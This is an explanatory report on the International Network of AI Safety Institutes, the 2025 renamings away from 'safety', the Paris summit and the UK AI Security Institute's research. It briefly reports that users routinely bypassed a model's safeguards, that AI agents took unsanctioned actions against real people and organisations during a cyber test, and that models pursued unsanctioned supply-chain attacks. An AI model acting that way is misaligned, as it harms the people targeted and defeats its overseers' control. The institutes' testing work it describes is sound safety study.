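# How the 2025 security and innovation rebrandings affected the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

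## What the network was set up to do in 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compare their methods and findings. The European Union and nine countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya) launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the same ten members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done. How much these name changes matter depends on what the ten governments agreed to in 2024, which was rather little.

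### AI safety institutes and their evaluations

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that gives a government its own technical experts to examine the most capable AI systems. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British government told Parliament that its institute would test advanced systems, research ways to make them safer, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The aim was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers argued that companies ran most tests of the most advanced systems in-house, so outsiders could not verify the results. They added that tests related to national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

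The British government's working definition of an evaluation is a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties, meaning what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The early list of subjects included help with cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons, bias, manipulation, and "loss of control", meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or self-replication. Evaluations produce findings rather than a pass or fail grade. In November 2024, for example, the British and American institutes published preliminary findings on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic. They had tested its biological and cyber capabilities, its performance on software tasks and its safeguards against harmful requests. TIME reported their finding that users could "routinely" get round the safeguards, which the institutes said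 was consistent with earlier research on other systems.

Testing of this sort depends on the companies' goodwill. The British government said that its institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for decisions to release one. Institutes most need pre-release access, a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it. In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), obtained such permission from Anthropic and from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), the agreements set a framework for access to major new models before and after release. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that the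 agreements were memoranda of understanding without legal force.

The British paper defined "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. It defined "AI security" more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft or leaks. Both subjects fell within the institute's scope from the start.

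### Why governments wanted to compare methods

By late 2024, several governments had institutes or were planning them, but they did not agree on basic terms. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives "frontier" model and "secure" system as examples. It also sets out the economic case for a common method. Having to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions can cost a company enough to keep it out of some markets. With a shared scale, each government could still choose how strict to be, much as governments do for cars and aircraft. Small institutes would also avoid repeating one another's research.

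CSIS also argued that the United States had its own reason to take part, because membership would give it direct contact with European regulators. Any common practice would apply mainly to American companies, and the European Union was about to write rules for the same companies under its AI Act.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, saw benefits in sharing test results, especially for institutes without their own access to models. But they warned that companies might become less willing to submit models voluntarily if they knew the results would be shared. Governments might also share results that affect national security, such as those on cyberattacks, only with countries that already exchange intelligence with them. These limits depended on company agreements and intelligence relationships outside the network, which its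 mission statement could not change.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

On 21 May 2024, leaders at the AI Seoul Summit adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network and listed steps that "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating evaluations. The UK government described the agreement to the press in firmer terms the same day, saying it committed the signatories to work together to launch the network.

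Gina Raimondo, then U.S. Secretary of Commerce, also announced that day that the United States would help launch the network and convene the institutes in the San Francisco area later that year. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), she argued that safety fosters innovation and said she hoped that societies upholding "human rights, safety, and trust" would write the rules for AI. China was not among the members. TIME reported that at the network's launch, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer warned in recorded remarks against letting the Chinese Communist Party write the rules for AI.

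Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but afterwards took part only through the European Union. Kenya, which had not signed, joined in September 2024, when Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed the list of members.

The ten members differed widely in funding and powers. CSIS estimated that an established institute typically had a budget of around $10 million a year and 20 to 30 staff, while Britain's had about £50 million a year. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would create an institute. The EU AI Office, the European Union's member body, was the only one with regulatory powers, which come from the AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), from the European think tank CFG, argues that the office is not really an AI safety institute. CFG also noted that the American institute had received $10 million for 2024/25 and that its funding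 depended on Congress each year, whereas Britain's funding ran to 2030.

The US Departments of Commerce and State co-hosted the first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024, and US AISI became the network's first chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International…* (2024), members had still to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet. Donald Trump had won the presidential election about two weeks before the meeting, and TIME called the effect on US AISI unclear. The network therefore began under a chair whose future was in doubt, for reasons unrelated to any institute's name.

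### The mission statement of November 2024

The ten members' founding text is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), which they issued on 21 November. They described the network as a forum for technical expertise and chose four areas to put first:

- Research: studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems and sharing the most relevant results.
- Testing: working towards common best practices, possibly with joint testing exercises (trials in which several members test the same models and compare methods and results) and an exchange of findings from tests at home.
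- Guidance: finding shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- Inclusion: sharing information and tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

The members hedged every entry, opening each with "We plan" and including either "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They also limited the whole list to work "in line with our mandates", so a government that changed its institute's mandate would change its part in the network without breaking any promise.

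The word "safety" occurs fifteen times in the body of this short text. Five are in the names of institutes, the network or the Seoul Statement. The other ten refer to the purpose or subject of the work. For example, the institutes "aim to advance AI safety", and the members want a common technical understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". The members did not define "safety". "Security" occurs once, in a list with safety, inclusivity and trust. "Measurement", the first subject in the network's present name, does not occur.

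From the beginning, the members wrote of AI's "enormous opportunities" and of cooperation that would "drive responsible innovation". Mentions of opportunity in a 2025 or 2026 text are therefore weak evidence of a new mission. If mentions of risk and harm disappeared, that would be stronger evidence, because in 2024 the members gave these as the reason for cooperating.

The members promised very little in return. The text does not oblige them to attend meetings, pay money, assign staff, test particular models or hand over results. It has no voting rule or secretariat, and it does not describe what a chair may do. It omits two ideas from Seoul, monitoring incidents and developing international standards. Neither this text nor the Seoul one provides for one government to share its access to a company's models with another. The members went slightly further in a companion statement on risk assessment,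 where the International Network of AI Safety Institutes called itself "committed" to establishing a shared scientific basis for such assessments, but said only that this "may involve" joint assessments.

The network is not based on a treaty and cannot make a company submit a model or delay a release. Outside the European Union, the member institutes had no such power at home either. Adan and colleagues, writing just before the launch, thought the network was better seen as a group of separate bodies than as a single one.

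### Mission, leadership and commitment

The network is so loosely organized that it can change a great deal without anyone amending a rule. Its mission, its leadership and its members' commitment help to show whether it has.

Evidence about the mission comes from official texts and from the members' work. The texts include the 2024 statement and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the press release that announced the new name. The work includes the risks members test for and the guidance they publish, such as the network's first best practice document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. Where the texts and the work differ, the work should count for more.

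Names are the least reliable evidence of what these bodies do. NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations in 2026, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) lists groups on risks and impacts and on chemical and biological security in the reorganised body. Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports a presidential order on the terms used across the federal government. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives the American institute's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but describes a unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities.

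Leading the network involves chairing it and convening it, which means hosting the meetings and shaping the agenda. The United States did both in November 2024, but different countries can fill these roles. In December 2025 the American institute hosted the members in San Diego, according to NIST, while Britain became Network Coordinator. The founding texts give the chair no powers, so the title alone is weak evidence of leadership.

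Member governments' commitment is the hardest to measure. Attendance is the easiest sign to find, but it requires the least of them. Joint testing takes more effort, and participation was uneven at the start, with experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes leading the first test. Staffing and funding indicate how seriously a government takes testing, though a large domestic budget may not benefit other countries. Three member governments also pledged research funds at the launch. Sharing model access would demand the most, because it puts a government's relations with companies at risk.

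A change in any of the three can follow a renaming without being caused by it. CFG had warned in 2024 that elections could redirect the institutes. Britain's government changed in July 2024, but its institute kept "safety" in its name for seven more months, so for that period at least, the new government can be observed apart from the new name. In the United States, the new administration and the new name both came in the first half of 2025, so their effects are much harder to separate.

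### Dates, May 2024 to autumn 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Leaders adopt the Seoul Statement of Intent | UK government |
| 4 July 2024 | Labour wins the British general election | CFG |
| 29 August 2024 | US AISI announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Jackson |
| September 2024 | The United States confirms Kenya as the tenth member | CSIS |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the American presidential election | TIME |
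| 20–21 November 2024 | The network launches in San Francisco, with the United States as chair | NIST |
| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris | NIST |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US AISI becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | FedScoop |
| Early December 2025 | Members meet in San Diego | NIST |
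| 9 December 2025 | Britain announces the network's new name and its own role as Network Coordinator | UK government |
| February 2026 | Britain's institute publishes the network's points of consensus and open questions | AI Security Institute |
| May 2026 | NIST drops "safety" from the name of its AI consortium | FedScoop |
| Mid-2026 | Members meet in Seoul and complete their first best practice document | AI Security Institute |
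| 29 September 2026 | President Trump orders the federal government to use the term "Super Intelligence" | Yadav |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI has become CAISSI | CNA |

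## The Paris AI Action Summit and the move from risk to opportunity

France hosted the third international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, less than three months after the network's launch. According to NIST, the network's members planned more joint testing before the summit and hoped to present shared principles there on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated material that can be used for fraud or sexual abuse. But the leaders' final statement mentions neither the institutes nor the network, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

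France had chosen the summit's name by May 2024 and American policy had changed by January 2025, so the summit was more a sign of the move away from risk than its cause. Leaders had endorsed the institutes' work in Seoul but did not do so again in Paris, which was a loss for the network.

### Title and agenda

Britain called its November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the meeting was meant to find next steps for the safe development of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. South Korea and Britain co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and France then held the AI Action Summit. In CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli takes "action" to mean AI adoption. She argues that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI, with innovation,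 investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries as the main themes.

France also held a larger summit, bringing together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited its summit to 100 people from 30 countries. Caroli notes that the larger scale made consensus harder but helped France attract investors, and the French government announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

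The institutes' work was still on the agenda but had a smaller place than before. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* lists trust in AI as one of five themes, alongside jobs, global governance, culture and innovation, and AI for the public interest. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* places the network in the "Trust in AI" track, along with an international scientific report on advanced AI and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul. Caroli found that discussion of the most serious risks, such as loss of human control, continued mostly at side events.

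The summit had its new title more than five months before President Trump's election, so the title was not a concession to him. The leaders in Seoul referred to "the upcoming AI Action Summit" in their declaration of 21 May 2024 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

### "Safety", "risk" and the institutes in the three statements

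The table compares the main text of each leaders' statement, without titles or annexes. The counts of "risk" include "risks" and "risk-based".

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| Uses of "safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 |
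| Uses of "risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Specific dangers | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | None in the leaders' text; ministers listed several the next day | Harm to information integrity |
| Safety institutes | No mention, but support for a research network | Support for creating and expanding them | No mention |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. They did not mention government institutes, which Britain and the United States were only then announcing.

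The leaders at the Seoul summit put safety beside innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", so the agenda had begun to widen well before Paris. But they also explicitly backed the institutes and annexed the statement of intent from which the network grew. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day, affirming the "unique role of AI safety institutes" and describing severe risks, including models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight by deception or copying themselves. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

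The Paris signatories did not take this up. In the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, their priorities are access to AI, openness and trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. They used "safety" four times, once in a list of topics for global reflection, once in saying that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", and twice in a sentence praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They used "risks" only for information integrity, and did not mention frontier models, severe harm or the thresholds. They also left out the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and over a hundred contributors had published shortly before the summit.

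The missing thresholds are the clearest evidence that a task was dropped, because ministers had tied that work to the Paris summit. The falling word counts are weaker evidence, since the Bletchley text is much longer than the other two. The number of signatories explains part of the vagueness, but China's signature in Paris does not explain why the word "catastrophic" disappeared, because China had accepted it at Bletchley.

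### Vice President Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on 11 February in his first foreign address since taking office. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) gives the full transcript. He opened by saying that his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, the title of a summit "a couple of years ago". He then made four points:

- The United States would keep its AI technology the "gold standard" and be the partner of choice for other countries.
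- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- American AI had to stay free of ideological bias and could not become a tool for censorship.
- AI policy would favour workers, by making them more productive instead of replacing them.

Vance criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and General Data Protection Regulation for burdening American companies, and said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on them. He also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

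Vance did address risk in two passages of his speech. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to work with allies to stop hostile governments from obtaining dangerous capabilities. Near the end, he said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", only that "focus matters".

He did not mention the safety institutes or the network. His objections to regulation hardly applied to them, apart from the EU AI Office. An American testing body that focused on national security and worked with companies on a voluntary basis could easily be consistent with the speech.

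The European leaders disagreed with Vance more about rules than about opportunity. Macron said at the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward", according to BBC News' *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, but the German broadcaster DW reported that he also favoured cutting red tape. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke directly after Vance, who did not stay to listen. Caroli observes that she too focused on action and optimism, and announced new public investment in AI.

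### The American and British refusals

The network's other eight members all signed the Paris statement. The two that refused had, with Singapore, led its first joint test.

The British Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no official reason. Other accounts point to what American negotiators reportedly disliked. Caroli mentions the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, lists existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future), environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. The published text covers the environment and the UN at some length but does not mention existential risk. If the Americans objected to that subject, they must have been reacting to an earlier draft or to the discussions around it.

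A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Read literally, this is close to the opposite of the American position, since Britain wanted the declaration to cover national security risks more fully.

The explanation did not convince everyone. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street insisted the decision was "about our own national interest" and not about the United States. According to Silicon UK's *US, UK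 Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, the prime minister's spokesperson also said they did not know why the United States had refused to sign.

Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it was probably not avoiding the environmental themes that reportedly troubled Washington. It also renamed its own institute three days later, which fits its stated concern with national security. Britain may still have wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, which it would have had little reason to admit.

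### What the network did in Paris

The American delegation apparently included nobody from US AISI, the network's first chair. Three days before the summit, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had scrapped plans for Commerce and Homeland Security officials to attend and had cancelled trips by representatives of the institute. The report relied on three anonymous sources, two close to Washington's plans and one briefed on them, and the Commerce Department and the institute did not immediately comment. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy confirmed that two of its own officials, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan, would go.

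The network still held its second meeting. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says Australia attended it "while at the summit". The department lists the network's ten members, including the United States, but does not say which of them attended. An American official from another office may have been there, but according to Reuters the chair's technical experts were not.

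The network's members also continued to work together, publishing a joint test on 10 February. The next day, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), listed a joint testing report with Japan among the country's initiatives. Its headline used the phrase "AI safety" on the same day that Vance said in Paris he was not there to talk about AI safety.

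### Whether the summit dropped safety or widened it

Opponents and supporters of the new direction largely agreed that the summit had moved away from safety. Caroli wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, and the European Policy Centre counted the lack of substantial safety commitments among the summit's "real failures". DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, argued much the same in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

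Supporters saw the same change and credited Vance with it. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised him for rejecting precautionary regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called his remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits about safety.

The other reading is that the leaders kept safety on the agenda while covering more subjects and involving more countries. The Australian government described the Paris statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and stressed its promise of AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact evidently also saw the statement as part of the safety agenda, because he warned that Britain risked its credibility on safe and trustworthy AI by refusing to sign. Supporters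 of this reading can point to the statement's 60 signatories and its attention to jobs, energy use and misleading content, which affect many people now. Despite her criticism, Caroli called the declaration the most inclusive of the three.

This argument has some merit, since inclusion was one of the network's own four priorities. But the earlier agenda was broader than it assumes. The Bletchley signatories had already listed fairness, bias, privacy and help for developing countries alongside the risks of frontier models. In Paris the signatories added subjects but also removed the passages on severe risks and on testing. Their concrete measures were a platform for public interest AI, observatories on AI and work, and an observatory on energy. The closest these came to the institutes' work was the inclusion of "audit" in a long list of projects that the platform could support. For a network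 that tests advanced models, the better supported claim is therefore that leaders dropped the subject, at least in their statement. That claim is wrong for the summit as a whole, since the network met there and published its results.

### What the summit changed for the network

Vance's speech cannot have shaped the Paris statement, because it came five days after all EU member governments had endorsed the text. They had done so by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The next day the Council circulated the text, with a minor change to its title, as the version for leaders to adopt. American negotiators may have influenced earlier drafts.

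American policy had also changed before the summit. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and signed his own on 23 January. Within about two weeks, the new administration decided to leave the institute's staff at home, which the French agenda did not require. In his speech, Vance cited the "recent executive order" and said that the administration was preparing an AI action plan to avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

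Even the idea of taking "safety" out of the American institute's name predated the summit. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, notes that Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced a bill in late 2024 to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. MacKenzie also links the British renaming to Paris, but based only on timing. The British government had probably begun preparing earlier, since three days is very little time to choose a new name and announce a new criminal misuse team.

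Without the summit, the network would probably still have had an American chair whose government was losing interest in "safety" and a British member that was turning towards security. But the summit took away the network's political support at the highest level. The leaders at Seoul had called for a network in writing, and nine months later a much larger group of leaders in Paris did not mention it. Such endorsements help officials justify their time and travel when a body has no treaty or budget of its own. The summit also made public a division among the members, with the chair's government in the minority.

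The members' formal commitments did not change. Nobody amended the mission statement, and no member left. After a later meeting in Vancouver, before the network changed its name, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources still described the members' purpose as advancing "AI safety science" and said their work affirmed the Seoul statement of intent.

### The India summit of February 2026

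The future of the summits was in doubt after Paris. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits and focusing on existing bodies such as those of the United Nations. But India, whose prime minister Narendra Modi had co-hosted the Paris summit, held the next one in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit, the third summit in a row without "safety" in its title.

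The network, by then NAAIMES, planned to hold a working meeting at the summit, much as it had in Paris. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* announced that members would meet there to compare lessons, try their approaches on real-world uses and agree priorities for the next phase. It said shared methods were needed to "build trust and support confident adoption", which is close to what Caroli thought France had meant by "action". A meeting of officials carries less weight than the endorsement that leaders gave in Seoul, and the announced agenda did not include the severe risks that ministers had listed there.

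## Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It was the first institute in the network to drop "safety" from its name. Kyle said its work would not change, and it mostly did not. The institute stopped working on bias, on which it had published little or nothing, and did more work on crime. It also expanded its research into dangerous behaviour by AI models themselves, though the new name might seem to exclude this. The more important change for the network was in who would receive the results. Kyle promised to share them with "allies", which may not include all the other members.

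### The announcement in Munich

Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the details in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

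The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the Ministry of Defence gained larger roles in the institute's work. A new criminal misuse team would research crime and security with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government was already planning to outlaw AI tools optimised for that purpose. The institute would also assess the risks of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

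The department added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Vance had raised both subjects in Paris three days earlier, so the exclusion removed a possible source of friction with Washington. Kyle (2025) gave a different reason when he wrote on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, that the change met "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute".

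On the same day as the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic that was separate from the institute's testing work. The government's new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated the agreement, which covered the use of AI in public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that the company's assistant, Claude, could help government agencies serve the public. He also said that Anthropic would keep working with the institute to evaluate AI capabilities. The government therefore wanted Anthropic as a supplier while also testing its models.

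The department called the whole package a "reset", in the same press release in which Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change".

### What Kyle told Parliament

Ten days later, Kyle gave a fuller explanation in the letter to Onwurah and in a written statement to both Houses, published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He told Parliament that the name "better reflects the team's essential remit" and the priorities it had always had. He said other parts of his department would continue to work on bias and discrimination, through efforts such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias, and AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

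He also ordered the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anybody can download and run an open model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers. He told Parliament that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to scrutinise models from every country.

Kyle's most important addition was a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, a possibility he wrote that Britain must not ignore. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which the leaders in Paris had left out of their statement. Loss of control therefore stayed in the remit, although anyone who had read only the department's February press release, which described only people misusing AI, could reasonably have thought otherwise.

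Part of the confusion comes from the word "security". Kyle used it to mean protecting the country from what people might do with AI, or what AI systems might do themselves. The government's narrower 2023 definition covered only the protection of AI systems, so it would exclude most of the institute's work.

### Whether the work changed

UK AISI publishes a dated list of its research posts and announcements going back to February 2024. The list is a better guide to the institute's work than the ministers' descriptions, though it leaves out any secret work. The table combines the list with the figures on money and staff.

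| | Before February 2025 | February 2025 to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 30 (May 2024) | More than 100 |
| Annual budget | About £50 million | £66 million, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Tests from early 2024 | Continued; far more published on cyberattacks in 2026 |
| Crime | Part of the remit | Grew, with its own team |
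| Models' own misbehaviour | Tests of agents; planned work on loss of control | Grew |
| Influence on people and society | Research on human-like AI; grants | Continued |
| Bias | In the 2023 plans; no listed post | Excluded |

Dropping bias changed the institute's stated aims more than its research. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. None of the titles or summaries in the institute's list of publications from before the renaming mentions bias. Its first technical report, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the abilities of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the strength of safeguards. Some staff may have worked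 on bias without publishing, but it was clearly not a main subject.

The institute's work on crime grew, as Kyle had said it would. In mid-2025 it described how it was tracking criminal uses of AI, and in December it set out its approach to AI-generated images of child abuse. In early 2026 it published a method for measuring how much text-based models could help people commit fraud and cybercrime. In Britain, the renaming and the change in the institute's work happened together, as ministers had planned.

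The institute would probably have paid more attention to cyberattacks even without its new name. It had tested models for cyber skills since early 2024, but none of its post titles included the word "cyber" until 2026, when nine did. In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly at multi-step simulated attacks. The next month it reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every few months. In July it estimated that recent open models, including China's DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The increase in posts came a year after the renaming and followed a rise in what the models could do.

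The best test of Kyle's claim is whether the institute kept researching the models' own misbehaviour, which a narrow security body might have dropped. In August 2024 it was planning a series of "safety cases" focused on loss of control, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Less than a month after the renaming, it explained its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control. In spring 2025 it released RepliBench, which tests whether AI systems can copy themselves. That November it reported on tests of three of Anthropic's Claude models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developers and users do not intend. By February 2026 it had awarded the first Alignment Project grants to 60 research projects, and total funding from the institute and its partners had reached £27 million.

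Later in 2026, during a routine cyber test at the institute, AI agents took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software or suppliers it relies on. In September it had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also attempted such attacks in simulations, more often than the company's earlier models. An agent that breaks into computers without permission is both a security problem and a loss of control, so the distinction between "safety" and "security" does little to help decide whether the institute should study it.

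In November, more than a year and a half after the institute dropped "safety" from its name, its directors made loss of control their main warning to the new prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

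Research on how AI affects people and society also continued after the renaming. In April 2025 the institute awarded 20 grants for "systemic safety" that it had advertised before the change. It later studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and in December 2025 the journal *Science* published its study of how conversational AI persuades people. The work on voters came close to misinformation, a topic that Sunak had promised to cover and that Kyle's exclusion of "freedom of speech" might have ruled out.

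The institute's work on safety cases did fade. The last post in its "Safety Cases" category dates from 10 February 2025, four days before the renaming, and only one later summary, from May 2025, mentions a safety case. The institute gave no explanation in its list of posts. Nobody in government had criticised this work, and the institute kept studying the risks that safety cases were supposed to address, so a change of research method seems a likelier reason than the new name.

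### Money, staff and control

The government gave the renamed institute more money. AISI's *About* page put its funding at £66 million per financial year in mid-2026, up from the roughly £50 million that CSIS had estimated in 2024. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, attributed the increase to a £240 million grant in 2025 and noted that the equivalent American agency received $10 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, nearly twice the institute's existing annual budget. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the chancellor confirmed the sum in the Budget.

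The Treasury also put money into security bodies outside the institute, including £165 million for work on biological threats and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical computer systems. The "security" label probably made it easier to argue for the institute's share of the same package, but this is hard to prove because its budget was already large by international standards before the name change.

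Staff numbers rose faster than the budget. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. DSIT (2026) reported more than 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026, and said the institute had by then tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The department still described the institute's field as "AI safety and security research".

The institute's scientific leadership barely changed when it was renamed. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist before and after the change, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer since May 2024, kept that post until she became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But the interim director by late 2025, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to Computer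 Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which is closer to the centre of government.

### The criticisms and Hogarth's reply

The most prominent complaints in February 2025 were about bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and doubted that anyone else in government had a plan for these harms. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics and told UKTN (2025) that it was "simply incorrect" to leave transparency and bias out of the task of making AI safe.

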